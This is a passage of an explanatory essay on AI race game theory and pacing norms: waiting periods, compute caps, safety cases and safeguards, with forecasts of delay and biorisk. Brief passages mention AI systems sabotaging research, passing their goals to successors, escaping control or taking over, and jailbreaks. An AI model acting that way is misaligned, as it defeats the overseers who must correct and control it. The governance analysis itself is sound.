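In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to hurry. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, the weak teams take the risks, and adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

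Armstrong and colleagues don't work out what happens when only one team commits to safety, but their assumptions imply an answer. Take two teams with µ = 1, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, so that both choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team binds itself to complete safety and the other doesn't change its choice, the other team wins seven times in eight and the risk falls only to 44%, which is close to a weakest-link result. But if the other team sees the commitment and believes it, its best choice rises to about s = 0.82, because it can take fewer risks and still have a good chance of winning. The risk of disaster then falls to 12%, and the committed team's chance of a safe win is one in three, up from one in four when neither team commits.

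A newer model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), has the same mechanism. Companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Risk again rises with the number of companies. Above a critical number, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

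### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would make companies in a race more willing to be careful. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. In their basic game, a developer can be cautious or race, and it gets one of four payoffs: a if both are cautious, b if it alone is cautious, c if it alone races, and d if both race. If p is the probability it gives to its rival being cautious, it should be cautious when

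**p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d**

Each of their five factors changes one of these quantities:

- **High trust** raises p. Showing rivals what the company is doing can help.
- **Shared upside** raises a, the value of mutual caution.
- **Low exposure** raises b, so that a cautious company loses less if its rival races.
- **Low advantage** lowers c, the reward for racing past a cautious rival.
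- **Shared downside** lowers d, the value of a race between both.

With invented payoffs of a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The developer's own payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Developer races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does (4 against 3 if the rival keeps its promise, and 1 against 0 if it races), so even complete trust in the rival gives a company no reason to hold back. If an industry body fines a company 2 points for racing past a rival that has kept its promise, only c changes, falling from 4 to 2.

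| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Developer races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual caution is now stable, because a developer that broke away would drop from 3 to 2. Mutual racing is stable too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on trust. Each developer should be cautious if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be cautious. If b also rose from 0 to 0.5, a probability above one third would be enough. A law that fined every racer 2 points, whatever its rival did, would make caution the better choice in both columns.

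Making a race more frightening can turn trust into a reason to race. If d falls from 1 to −1 in the original table and nothing else changes, each company wants to race if the other is cautious and to be cautious if the other races. A company that is confident of its rival's restraint therefore has more reason to race. Askell and colleagues note that their account of trust doesn't hold in games of this type.

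Trust between AI companies is likely to reinforce itself. A company that visibly trusts its rival more gives the rival a reason to trust it in return, and distrust can grow in the same way. Repeated dealings usually make cooperation easier, because a company can build a reputation early and rivals can retaliate if it cheats.

### What rivals can see

Firms in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change their development speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, on a scale where the firms' top speed is 1. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. This risk does not fall as the gap widens, and the less capable firm adds nothing to it.

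A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The result depends on the effective hazard, a single number for the risk that racing brings:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, so either outcome can last. If its rival always races, a leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once. This small difference is enough to keep the leader racing. Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries. At g = 0.75 they are 0.25 and 0.5, so an effective hazard of 0.9 would rule out unconditional racing. Norms that speed up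 safety research could therefore make limits on pace easier to keep.

Secrecy makes norms of restraint harder to keep. If rivals see a model only when it is deployed, a developer that breaks the norm can race unnoticed until then. With a six-month lag before detection and g = 0.5, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development before anyone can respond. At low risk, restraint fails however short the lag is. At moderate risk, it survives only if the lag is short enough, and at high risk it can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten the lag.

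This is compatible with the finding that information is dangerous, because the two models concern different uses of it. Teams that choose only once can use knowledge of a rival's capability only to judge how close the race is, while teams that choose repeatedly can also use it to check whether the rival has kept its word, and then respond.

Openness can still discourage firms from stopping early. A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. The paper models two firms that cannot restart once they stop, and each may suspect that the other would never stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable outcomes. In that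 case, faster detection at first makes early stopping unstable, because it gives each firm more reason to wait for the other to stop. Early stopping becomes stable again only once detection is fast enough.

### Voluntary commitments and over-regulation

The Anh Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which companies copy the strategies that earn the most instead of calculating the best reply. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two companies racing for a large prize. Safe work costs extra and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work proceeds at a higher speed s, but a company that wins with unsafe work loses everything with probability p.

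At s = 1.5, the race has three zones. If p is below 33%, hurrying is better for both companies, and they hurry. If p is above 78%, caution is better for both and spreads on its own. Between these values, hurrying spreads even though caution would be better for both, so a rule is needed only in this zone.

A regulator that punishes all unsafe work may suppress useful risk-taking in the low-risk zone, and early on it often can't tell which zone a technology is in. Han and colleagues therefore let companies choose whether to promise safety. The promise takes effect only if both sides agree. This gives five strategies:

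- promise, and keep the promise if the other side also promises, but never punish a cheat;
- make no promise, but work safely anyway;
- promise, then cheat;
- make no promise and work unsafely;
- promise, keep the promise if the other side also promises, and punish a partner that cheats.

In the main simulations, punishment reduces the cheat's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. It also reduces the punisher's speed, by 0.3 or 1. In another version, an outside institution punishes cheats without slowing the other companies.

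Open risk-takers dominate when the risk is low, and companies that promise and punish dominate in the lower part of the middle zone. These companies win there because they work unsafely against anyone who refuses to promise, so a refuser gains no speed advantage over them. Commitments therefore work better than no rule in the middle zone, and better than a rule for all in the low-risk zone when punishment does a lot of harm to the punished company and little to the punisher. They also produce less unsafe work than general punishment in much of the middle zone. At p = 0.75 and above, safe behaviour dominates with or without commitments. Commitments need effective punishment, because companies that promise and then cheat survive when punishment is weak.

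The main difficulty in applying this model to frontier AI is its assumption that a setback harms only the risk-taker, which loses its winnings. Under that assumption, hurrying counts as good for society even at a 30% chance of a setback. That is a reasonable view of a start-up that may lose its investors' money. But if a setback could kill bystanders, hurrying is desirable in a narrower range of conditions, perhaps almost none, and the freedom to refuse a commitment is no longer an advantage.

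*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general model and another that adapts it. A weak minimum standard for the adapter alone can lead the general developer to invest less in safety than it would with no regulation. Well-chosen minimum standards for both companies can make the technology safer and leave both better off, because each can then count on the other's investment.

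Han has since tested the race on people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed 338 participants who played in pairs for at least five rounds. Unsafe work moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Unsafe choices were no rarer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and players' attitudes to risk did not predict unsafe choices.

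An exploratory analysis found that players were more likely to choose unsafe work if their opponent had just done so. For a player who had just played safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing unsafe work were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this was significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. These associations can't establish that one player's choice caused the other's, but they fit the self-reinforcing shape and suggest that racing can spread in the same way as restraint. A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), ran the game with language models and extended it to more than two companies. The models adopted more extreme policies than people did, so they may not represent human decision-makers well.

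### Objections to the models

The assumed payoffs largely determine the results. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the race doesn't have the payoffs that define a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes earlier work that treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which restraint is best for states that can rely on each other. The paper adds the possibility that winning does the winner more harm than good. A developer that already prefers mutual caution to winning needs assurance that its rivals will be cautious too, while one that prefers winning needs a penalty or a different reward to make caution worthwhile.

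Modellers reply that they aim to find out which assumptions matter. Askell and colleagues say they analyse pessimistic scenarios in which the first company to arrive has at least a moderate advantage, and accept that this advantage may not exist. They don't believe that companies are driven only by profit, but assume it to examine a kind of worst case. Fudenberg and Koh report results for a range of risks, and show that one of their main findings also holds for much more general profit functions. These replies justify using the models to identify what a norm depends on, but not to predict the percentage by which it would cut risk.

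Some of the simplifications concern the world outside the race. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all contests and leaving out the social setting. Companies can also share safety tests or agree to share extraordinary profits, and either would change the payoffs.

Most of these models also reduce safety to one number or a choice between two options. A real developer can protect its weights well but test its models badly, and the harm from each kind of failing depends differently on how many developers share it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation comes in degrees, that companies may defect without meaning to, and that rivals may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. Splitting safety into separate norms, as the table above does, partly answers this objection. However, it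 makes the models harder to apply, because a company could trade compliance with one norm against another.

Real developers also differ in their lead and in their beliefs. Armstrong and colleagues assume equal enmity between all teams. They mention unequal enmity and uncertain information as possible refinements, but think the simple version is enough to give useful insights. Leads are easier to add, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* already includes them. In its model, if safety is not too far behind, a leader may wait for its rival to catch up, and then both pace themselves.

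Differences in belief are a harder problem, because in that model both firms know the true risk. Suppose one developer believes the risk is in the range where only racing is stable, and another believes it is in the range where only pacing is stable. Better monitoring would show the more worried developer that its rival is racing, but would give the rival no reason to stop. Evidence that raised the rival's estimate of the risk might do more to support a limit on pace than another developer signing a code.

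## How much delay would limits on the pace of AI research bring?

Whether a limit on pace is worth keeping depends partly on how much time it gains. In late 2026 several forecasters estimated this, mostly using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. Their estimates for the steps that Amodei has proposed or taken at Anthropic range from a few days to about five months.

### Four ways to slow down

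A waiting period needs an exact starting point and an exact list of what it forbids. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Wang, 2026) suggests that a developer may use any checkpoint (a saved version of a model) only for safety testing until a set number of days after filing its hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the developer can't swap in a different model later. Wang would start at 10 days and perhaps go up to 90, because some problems, such as those in swarms of AI agents, take longer to surface.

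Wang would let the developer keep training the model during the wait. Blocking training too would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate unused while training was paused.

The AI Futures Project calls a waiting period a deployment lag. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) defines a lag of X months as a rule that AI research may use only models at least X months old, or models no more capable than those the developer had trained X months ago. It distinguishes this from a freeze, which bars models above a fixed level of capability from assisting research.

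A cap on computing power limits the share that a developer uses to make its models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), this share includes experiments with algorithms and data, the production of training data, training itself, and AI agents working on any of these, even if the work also makes models safer. In the paper's made-up example, a company uses 66% of its computing power this way before the cap. Afterwards, most of that goes to serving customers, and some goes to safety research and monitoring for misuse.

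A delay to one training run is narrower than either, because the developer's researchers continue with smaller experiments and existing models.

Under safety-case-based pacing, how long a company pauses development depends on evidence rather than a fixed schedule. A safety case is a structured argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes the company as having to make this argument before it deploys a model. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

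A company could break a cap or a waiting period by using computers that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even waiting periods need audited reports of how each company uses its computing power. In the full version of the cap proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have companies log every job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. They think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat.

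### How a rule becomes a delay

The AI Futures Project's model is built around a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI. A waiting period weakens this loop by making researchers use older AI, while a cap does so by leaving fewer chips for experiments, training and AI agents.

A 60-day wait for one model delays progress by much less than 60 days, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research four times as fast as people working alone, and the previous model already makes it 3.5 times as fast. During the wait, the company does as much research as it would have done in 52.5 days with the new model, so it loses 7.5 days. If the previous model only doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 30 days.

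These losses add up over several generations of models, and each loss also postpones the next model. The total delay can therefore be longer than a single wait. It is largest when each model is much better than the one before, which is also when progress is fastest.

Lifland reports the effect on two milestones. The earlier is AI that matches the best humans at AI research and can fully automate it, and the later is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's latest model to estimate the delay to a third milestone, superintelligence, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

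| Rule | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 5 months | no estimate |

Lifland gives a single range for waits of 60 to 90 days, so the table lists its lower end for 60 days and its upper end for 90. His figures are medians from wide distributions. For the longer waits, he assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. A rule that covered only major releases would allow many small improvements between them.

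Gould and Bostock's figures do not independently confirm Lifland's, because both come from the same family of models. The endpoints and assumptions differ, though, and the later endpoint probably explains much of the gap between the figures. By the time AI research is fully automated, a 14-day wait has delayed progress by about 14 days, and the delay keeps growing on the way to superintelligence.

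Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run gains much less time. Lifland estimates a median gain of 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive, and thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted unilaterally would gain more if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, because it applies to each new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, optimistically supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's model Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days.

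### Caps compared with waiting periods

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add about a year before the intelligence explosion, meaning runaway growth in capabilities once AI automates its own development. That is several times the delay from a 60-day wait, but a 15% cap is a much stricter rule, so the figures don't show that caps are the better kind of limit.

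A simple formula shows why the two work so differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45**

Labour includes work by both people and AI, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If using an older model makes this labour 10% less productive, progress slows by about 6%. If a cap cuts the computing power for research from 66% of the company's total to 15%, progress slows by about half, even with no loss of labour. The real effect would be larger, because AI systems that do research also need chips, so the cap would reduce labour too.

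A percentage cap permits more computing as a company buys more chips. Bodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, reports that computing power grows by about 180% a year in the AI Futures Project's model, nearly tripling. At that rate, after about 17 months, 15% of the total would be as much computing power as 66% was at the start. Westover would avoid this with an absolute limit, such as 10% of what a company spent on computing at the end of 2026.

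Caps and waiting periods also gain time at different stages. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has little effect at first and a growing effect as AI does more of the research. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and the AI available to help with safety is better. A waiting period also delays when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. It probably also lets the public use a model before the company's own researchers do, which gives society more warning.

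Lifland and Dean think caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, though they say they may change their minds. Ideally they would use both, as the California bill SB 27 would (discussed in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). If one proved much more feasible, they would push for that one. The two norms are therefore close enough in value that their expected ranking should depend on which one developers are more likely to follow.

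That probability depends on how easy each rule is to evade. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht 2026) describes limits on inputs such as computing power as fairly easy to game. A company under a cap has an incentive to describe borderline work as customer service or safety research. To evade a waiting period, it would instead have to hide which model its researchers were using.

### Stopping when a model looks dangerous

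According to Lifland, Amodei sees more promise in blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. The AI Futures Project itself made much of the case for this approach in August 2026. A fixed cap brings most of its delay while models are still relatively weak. A good system of safety cases would let development continue while it was safe and stop it when it wasn't, so the delay would come when it was most useful.

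Requiring an auditor's approval would also reward precautions other than going slowly. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, a waiting period would only slow the work down. An approval requirement would make the company withdraw the model and fix the problem. It would also give the company a reason to choose a less efficient design that is easier to monitor. In one of the project's illustrations, a full-speed race carries a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly, and a good system of risk assessment lowers this to about 40% while the US stays ahead of China.

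Westover replies that neither the tests nor the institutions are ready. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of doing serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and might approve dangerous work. Regulators could also favour one company over another, which is harder to do with a numerical cap.

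Even if every deployment were tested perfectly, spies could steal the recipe for a dangerous model before its developer deployed or even built it. Westover compares waiting for the threshold to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than expected. Rivals also have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later, but a company that slows down now shows them that it is serious.

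The two positions overlap. In August the project preferred risk limits in principle, and Westover still wants a science of risk assessment but objects to relying on it before it exists. Until then, Westover would accept a six-month waiting period, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a strict limit on computing power. Leicht also favours a sequence that combines limits on inputs, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and limits on speed.

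There is no delay estimate for safety-case-based pacing to compare with the others. The delay would be zero if the auditors approved everything, and it could last for years if no company could make a convincing case. Westover considers it a smaller objection that pausing too long would delay the benefits of AI and could let an adversary get ahead.

### How much the estimates depend on the speed of automation

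Bodkin changed one part of the AI Futures Project's model. It concerns research taste, the judgement that tells a researcher which experiments are worth running and which results will hold up. Bodkin split this into two skills:

- **Transfer** is judging whether a gain in a small experiment will survive in a large one. AI can learn this from quick feedback.
- **Validity** is judging whether the thing measured matters in the real world, which is much harder to check.

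In the project's model, taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Bodkin kept that rate for transfer but reduced it to 0.5 for validity. The date at which AI can automate nearly all white-collar work then moved 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029. That is at least four times the delay Lifland expects from a 60 to 90 day wait.

This changes when AI would arrive without any rule, and it also affects how long the rule would delay AI's arrival. If AI is slow to take over research, each new model adds less to the speed of research, and a company loses less by waiting for it. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage because a waiting period has its largest effect in the fast and dangerous scenarios, and people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can agree to the wait while expecting to lose little.

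By contrast, a disagreement about Anthropic's recent progress gives a reason to favour caps on chips. METR estimated that AI itself accounts for 80% of the past year's speed-up in the company's research, while Tadepalli puts the share below 50%. When researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, and some of the speed-up comes from those extra chips. If Tadepalli is right, restricting researchers to an older model would slow research less than METR's figure suggests, and limiting chips would slow it more. The question is unsettled, so using both limits is a reasonable hedge.

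### Stored-up computing power

Critics of pauses argue that delayed progress happens quickly once a pause ends. How quickly depends on the rule. Suppose a company spends a year under a rule that limits research to 15% of its computing power. If the cap then ended and the company went back to using 66% for research, its computing power for research would jump to about 4.4 times the amount from the day before.

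The jump in research chips would not cancel the whole delay. The company would have as many chips for research as if the cap had never existed, but it would still lack the discoveries those chips would have produced during the year. It would catch up on some of them quickly, so the intelligence explosion could come later but also be faster, which would leave less time to notice mistakes. Raising the cap in small steps would reduce this danger.

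The AI Futures Project is worried enough about this problem in a long international slowdown to propose that countries be able to destroy each other's computing hardware if the agreement collapses. It worries less about a slowdown in one country, which could not last as long. Some progress could also continue during a total pause. Companies might produce training data to use afterwards, and engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

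A waiting period leaves much less room for a sudden catch-up in progress when it ends. Researchers then gain access to models that are newer by the length of the wait, and the company has been training and selling those models all along.

### Rivals outside the rule

A developer that ignores the rule can catch up and then set the pace of the frontier. Among the rivals of American companies, critics worry most about China. The AI Futures Project puts the raw US lead at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. A halt would leave it with less to copy.

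On these figures, a rule that gains up to five months fits within the US lead. A 15% cap that gains a year uses up roughly all of it, and anything much longer needs China's cooperation. The objection is stronger between American companies, which are often only a few months apart, so a cap or a long wait would have to cover all of the leading ones.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the main American advantage is in chips, so the lead shouldn't be measured in months. The US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and a leading US company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes the US company's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so it could slow down considerably without falling behind.

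The 15% cap would be slightly too strict for that. If both companies would otherwise spend 66% of their computing power on research, the capped US company would have about 0.8 times as much for research as its uncapped rival, and its lead would slowly shrink. The two would have equal amounts at a cap of about 19%. The US company would have twice as much at a cap of about 38%, a ratio that Parrack suggests for a country that wants to widen its lead. A cap that rivals can't exploit may therefore have to be looser than the 15% cap behind the estimate of a year's delay.

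Parrack's argument weakens if China pools its chips in one project while US companies stay divided, or if export controls fail and China obtains many more chips. Theft also matters, but it is partly a reason to slow down, because a lead is worth little if a state can steal the model behind it, and a slower pace gives companies time to improve their security. The AI Futures Project thinks the US could even end up further ahead by slowing down. But companies would have to spend the extra time on security, and neither a cap nor a waiting period requires that.

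### How much delay is enough?

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Amodei thinks the same delay would have been almost useless in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little about alignment risks by studying them. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

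Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's waiting period would not bring a year of delay. In their results, lengthening the wait from 14 to 60 days adds just under two days of delay for each extra day of waiting. If that rate held for longer waits, a wait of about six months would bring one year of delay, and a wait of about a year would bring two. Amodei's proposal would allow a government agency to lengthen the wait substantially, so it could in principle reach a year of delay, but a fixed wait of 60 to 90 days would not.

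Lifland doubts that even two years would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because even with AI's help, researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly rejects the idea that good engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Larsen and Dean would use the year of delay from a 15% cap to set up a more durable arrangement.

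Part of this dispute is about how much risk is acceptable. The fall in risk from 75% to 40% in the AI Futures Project's illustration is large, but almost nobody would accept the risk that remains. Someone can therefore believe that an extra year is extremely valuable and still far too little. But Amodei also says that the right choices can make the risks "very small". That disagreement is substantive and depends on how hard alignment is, which can't be determined by modeling delay.

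Delay improves safety only if someone uses the extra time for safety work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its chips between capability research, safety research and customers. Moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one version of the model and from 25% to 14% in a more optimistic one, without changing when new capabilities arrive. Of the tested rules that also slow capability research, the best lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most one more percentage point.

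In Gan's model, nearly all of the benefit comes from safety research and very little from delay. The model limits how long the regulator may delay any capability and how much service customers may lose, so it does not test a slowdown of many years. Its results are still evidence against a cap that only moves chips from research to customers. They also make the AI Futures Project's version, which reserves 25% of computing power for published safety research, look better than a plain limit on capability research.

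Delay can also help people outside the laboratories. Leicht notes that people defending computer systems may still be dealing with one powerful model when a freely available equivalent appears, and that passing a law can take longer than a generation of models lasts. Even a few months would help with these problems, and addressing them doesn't require solving alignment first.

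## How much would testing, safeguards and openness reduce risk?

Testing, safeguards and openness are harder to compare than limits on pace because their effects have no common measure like months of delay. Researchers have asked experts to rate these norms, or asked forecasters how likely a disaster would be with and without them. In a few cases, a developer has measured what happened when it followed or broke a norm.

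### Expert ratings

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures AI developers could take. About 41% of the experts worked in academia, 40% in non-profit organisations and only 8% in industry. The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. They could also mark a measure as not technically feasible.

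The table lists the eight measures that did best on how strongly the experts agreed and how often they chose the measure for their preferred combination of ten. Each range shows the lowest and highest agreement across the risks.

| Measure | Agree that it would effectively reduce the risk | Consider it technically feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | 98% |
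| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% | 99% |
| Independent audit of the model before deployment | 62–87% | 98% |
| Outside assessment of how the company tests for dangerous capabilities | 63–83% | 97% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | 99% |
| Risk committees, risk officers and similar structures | 59–79% | 99% |
| Risk limits, set by a third party, that trigger a halt | 51–78% | 97% |
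| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | 98% |

Incident reporting, risk assessments and independent audits stood out, but the survey can't reliably rank those three against each other. With 76 respondents, a result of 80% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The feasibility ratings are even less useful for distinguishing between measures, since at least 91% of the experts thought each of the 27 was technically feasible. These ratings also don't measure whether companies would be willing to act, and a company that is technically able to halt development when an outside body tells it to may still refuse.

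Experts can agree that a measure would reduce a risk while expecting the reduction to be small. Suppose ten experts judge two measures. All ten think the first would cut a risk by 2%. Six think the second would cut it by 50%, and the other four think it would do nothing. Agreement that the measure would help is 100% for the first and 60% for the second, but the average estimate of the second's effect is 30%, fifteen times as large as the first's.

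An earlier survey, by Jonas Schuett and colleagues in 2023, is even less suited to estimating effects. According to Uuk and colleagues, it examined expert consensus on safety practices for AGI in general, and its purely quantitative method gave little insight into the experts' reasoning. Experts can agree that every company should adopt a practice because it is cheap, or because any responsible business would, without believing that it would prevent many accidents.

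Uuk and colleagues did collect reasons and ask about particular risks. But they had selected measures with expert support, a record of success in related fields or a plausible link to lower risk, so it is not surprising that most scored well.

The survey also assumed that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw them. The answers are therefore relevant to the full-adoption ranking but provide little evidence about the expected ranking. An audit may achieve much less than the audits these experts had in mind if the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can withhold unfavorable evidence.

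### Forecasts with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study in which participants gave probabilities instead of stating agreement. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then repeated the estimate, first assuming that AI had gained certain capabilities and then assuming that safeguards were also in place.

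| Assumption | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, frontier developers would have to keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Major economies would require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. Together these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds, or 0.85 of 0.95 percentage points.

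Of the methods in use, this one comes closest to estimating what would happen if everyone adopted a norm. Participants imagined the same world with and without the safeguards and estimated the probability of the same outcome in each case. The difference between their two estimates is the norm's value at 100% coverage in the expected-value formula. This difference is also meaningful outside the survey, since a fall of 0.85 percentage points in the annual risk of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths prevents at least 850 deaths a year on average.

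The 0.4% figure is for both parts together, including the screening of DNA orders, which is done by DNA companies, not AI developers. The norm for developers would therefore achieve less if DNA companies didn't screen.

The forecast also gives the value at only one level of coverage. Safeguards against misuse are a weakest-link norm, so if each of five developers independently complies with probability 0.9, the norm delivers on average only 59% of its full benefit. If, for illustration, the developers' safeguards produced the whole fall in risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, the expected risk at that compliance rate would be about 0.75%, nearly twice the risk under full compliance.

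Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about how AI capabilities would change the risk. Most people in both groups also thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. They could still be right about the consequences of a capability after misjudging when it would arrive, but the error is a reason for caution about their other answers.

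### A laboratory check on the forecasts

A later experiment tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, one of the steps between a capable model and an epidemic. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices laboratory materials, minimal instructions and eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Active Site randomly assigned the novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several models from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

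Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 forecasters had predicted.

| Group | Predicted success with internet only | Predicted success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

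Here the experts and the superforecasters did differ, and the people who knew most about viruses were the least accurate. The groups are small, so this is weak evidence that superforecasters would also be better at predicting the effects of norms. But it is a reason to include superforecasters on any panel that ranks norms, and the survey of 27 measures did not include them.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change makes sense because novices are only one source of danger and models keep improving.

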